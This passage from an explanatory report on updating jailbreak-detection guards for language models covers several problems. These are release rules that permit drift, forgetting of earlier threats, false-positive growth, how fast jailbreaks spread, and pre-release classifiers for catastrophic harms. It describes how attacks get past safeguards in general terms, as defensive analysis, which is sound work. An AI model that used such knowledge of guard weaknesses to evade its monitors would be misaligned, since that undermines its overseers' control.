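A developer who copies this rule should fix two weaknesses in it. The rule allows a drop of 5 points at every update, so F1 on an early threat could fall from 97 to 82 in three updates. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this. The rule also relies on F1, which can stay high despite many false positives. On a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, a guard that blocked every attack and 105 harmless messages would pass with an F1 of 95, even though its false positive rate was 10.5%.

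Neither problem appears in Sangfor's published results. After six updates, F1 on the first threat was 96.2, down from 96.7 just after the update for that threat. On the gambling test, the false positive rate was 1.5% just after the gambling update. But the test for dangerous safety advice contains only 56 harmless messages, so one false alarm changes its false positive rate by almost two percentage points.

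Updates also need general tests. Across the six updates, F1 rose on five of Sangfor's six general safety benchmarks. On the other, it ended close to where it started, but it fell from 77.8 to 73.8 after the gambling update and recovered only with the next one. The release rule covers only the new threats, so it could not have stopped an update that did lasting damage on that benchmark.

Yang and colleagues trained one copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten techniques in turn, and it eventually detected 100% of attacks with each. But they tested each technique straight after its own update, so the results don't show whether the final version still detected attacks using the first. Their ordinary prompts are a better test of forgetting. F1 on these stayed near 85 when updates changed only the small set of added weights, and was 80 when updates changed all of the guard's weights.

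Before each release, a developer should therefore rerun the tests for every earlier threat, including those with harmless messages that resemble attacks, and measure the false positive rate on new ordinary messages. That rate needs a fixed limit because increases too small to look harmful can add up. If each update adds 0.02 percentage points, 15 updates will raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, which means 300 more blocked messages a day on a service that handles 100,000. The developer can also run the new guard alongside the old one for a few hours without letting it block anything, and read the messages on which the two disagree.

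### When learning after the event is acceptable

Learning from successful attacks can work only if the developer notices them. It cannot work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can neither monitor nor update the copies. For a hosted service, the share of successful attacks that monitoring catches matters as much as the speed of the update.

Updates also have to arrive faster than the attack spreads. Suppose again that the developer notices a new jailbreak after about 20 successes. Users share it, and the total number of successes keeps doubling until the update takes effect.

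| Time for total successes to double | Total if the update takes one day | Total if the update takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 22 | 40 |
| One day | 40 | 2,560 |

The faster a jailbreak spreads, the more damage a slow update does. The public jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly enough for weekly retraining to keep up. An attacker who uses a program to produce and share variants could be much faster.

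Finally, relying on updates is safe only if no single successful attack can cause a catastrophe. Suppose one harmful answer in a thousand led to a disaster. If 15 new threats appeared in two months, as at Sangfor, and each succeeded 40 times before its update, there would be 600 harmful answers and a 45% chance of at least one disaster. Cutting the successes to 22 per threat would still leave a 28% chance. Montasser and colleagues' limit on how often a live attacker can succeed does not help here either, because it ignores how much damage each success does.

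For harms this severe, a developer needs strong protection before release. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, are one example of such protection. Piet and colleagues point out that the design does not address how attacks change over time, so the developer still has to monitor and retrain the classifiers.

A developer can also delay a model's release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the developer's safeguards and on how it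 tests them.

A service can treat harm categories differently. If a new jailbreak obtains gambling tips, the developer can reasonably fix the guard the next day. For requests about biological weapons, the developer can set a much lower threshold for blocking and hold back doubtful answers until a slower check finishes. Harmless questions about biology will then go unanswered more often, but the developer will not have to wait for a successful attack before improving the guard.
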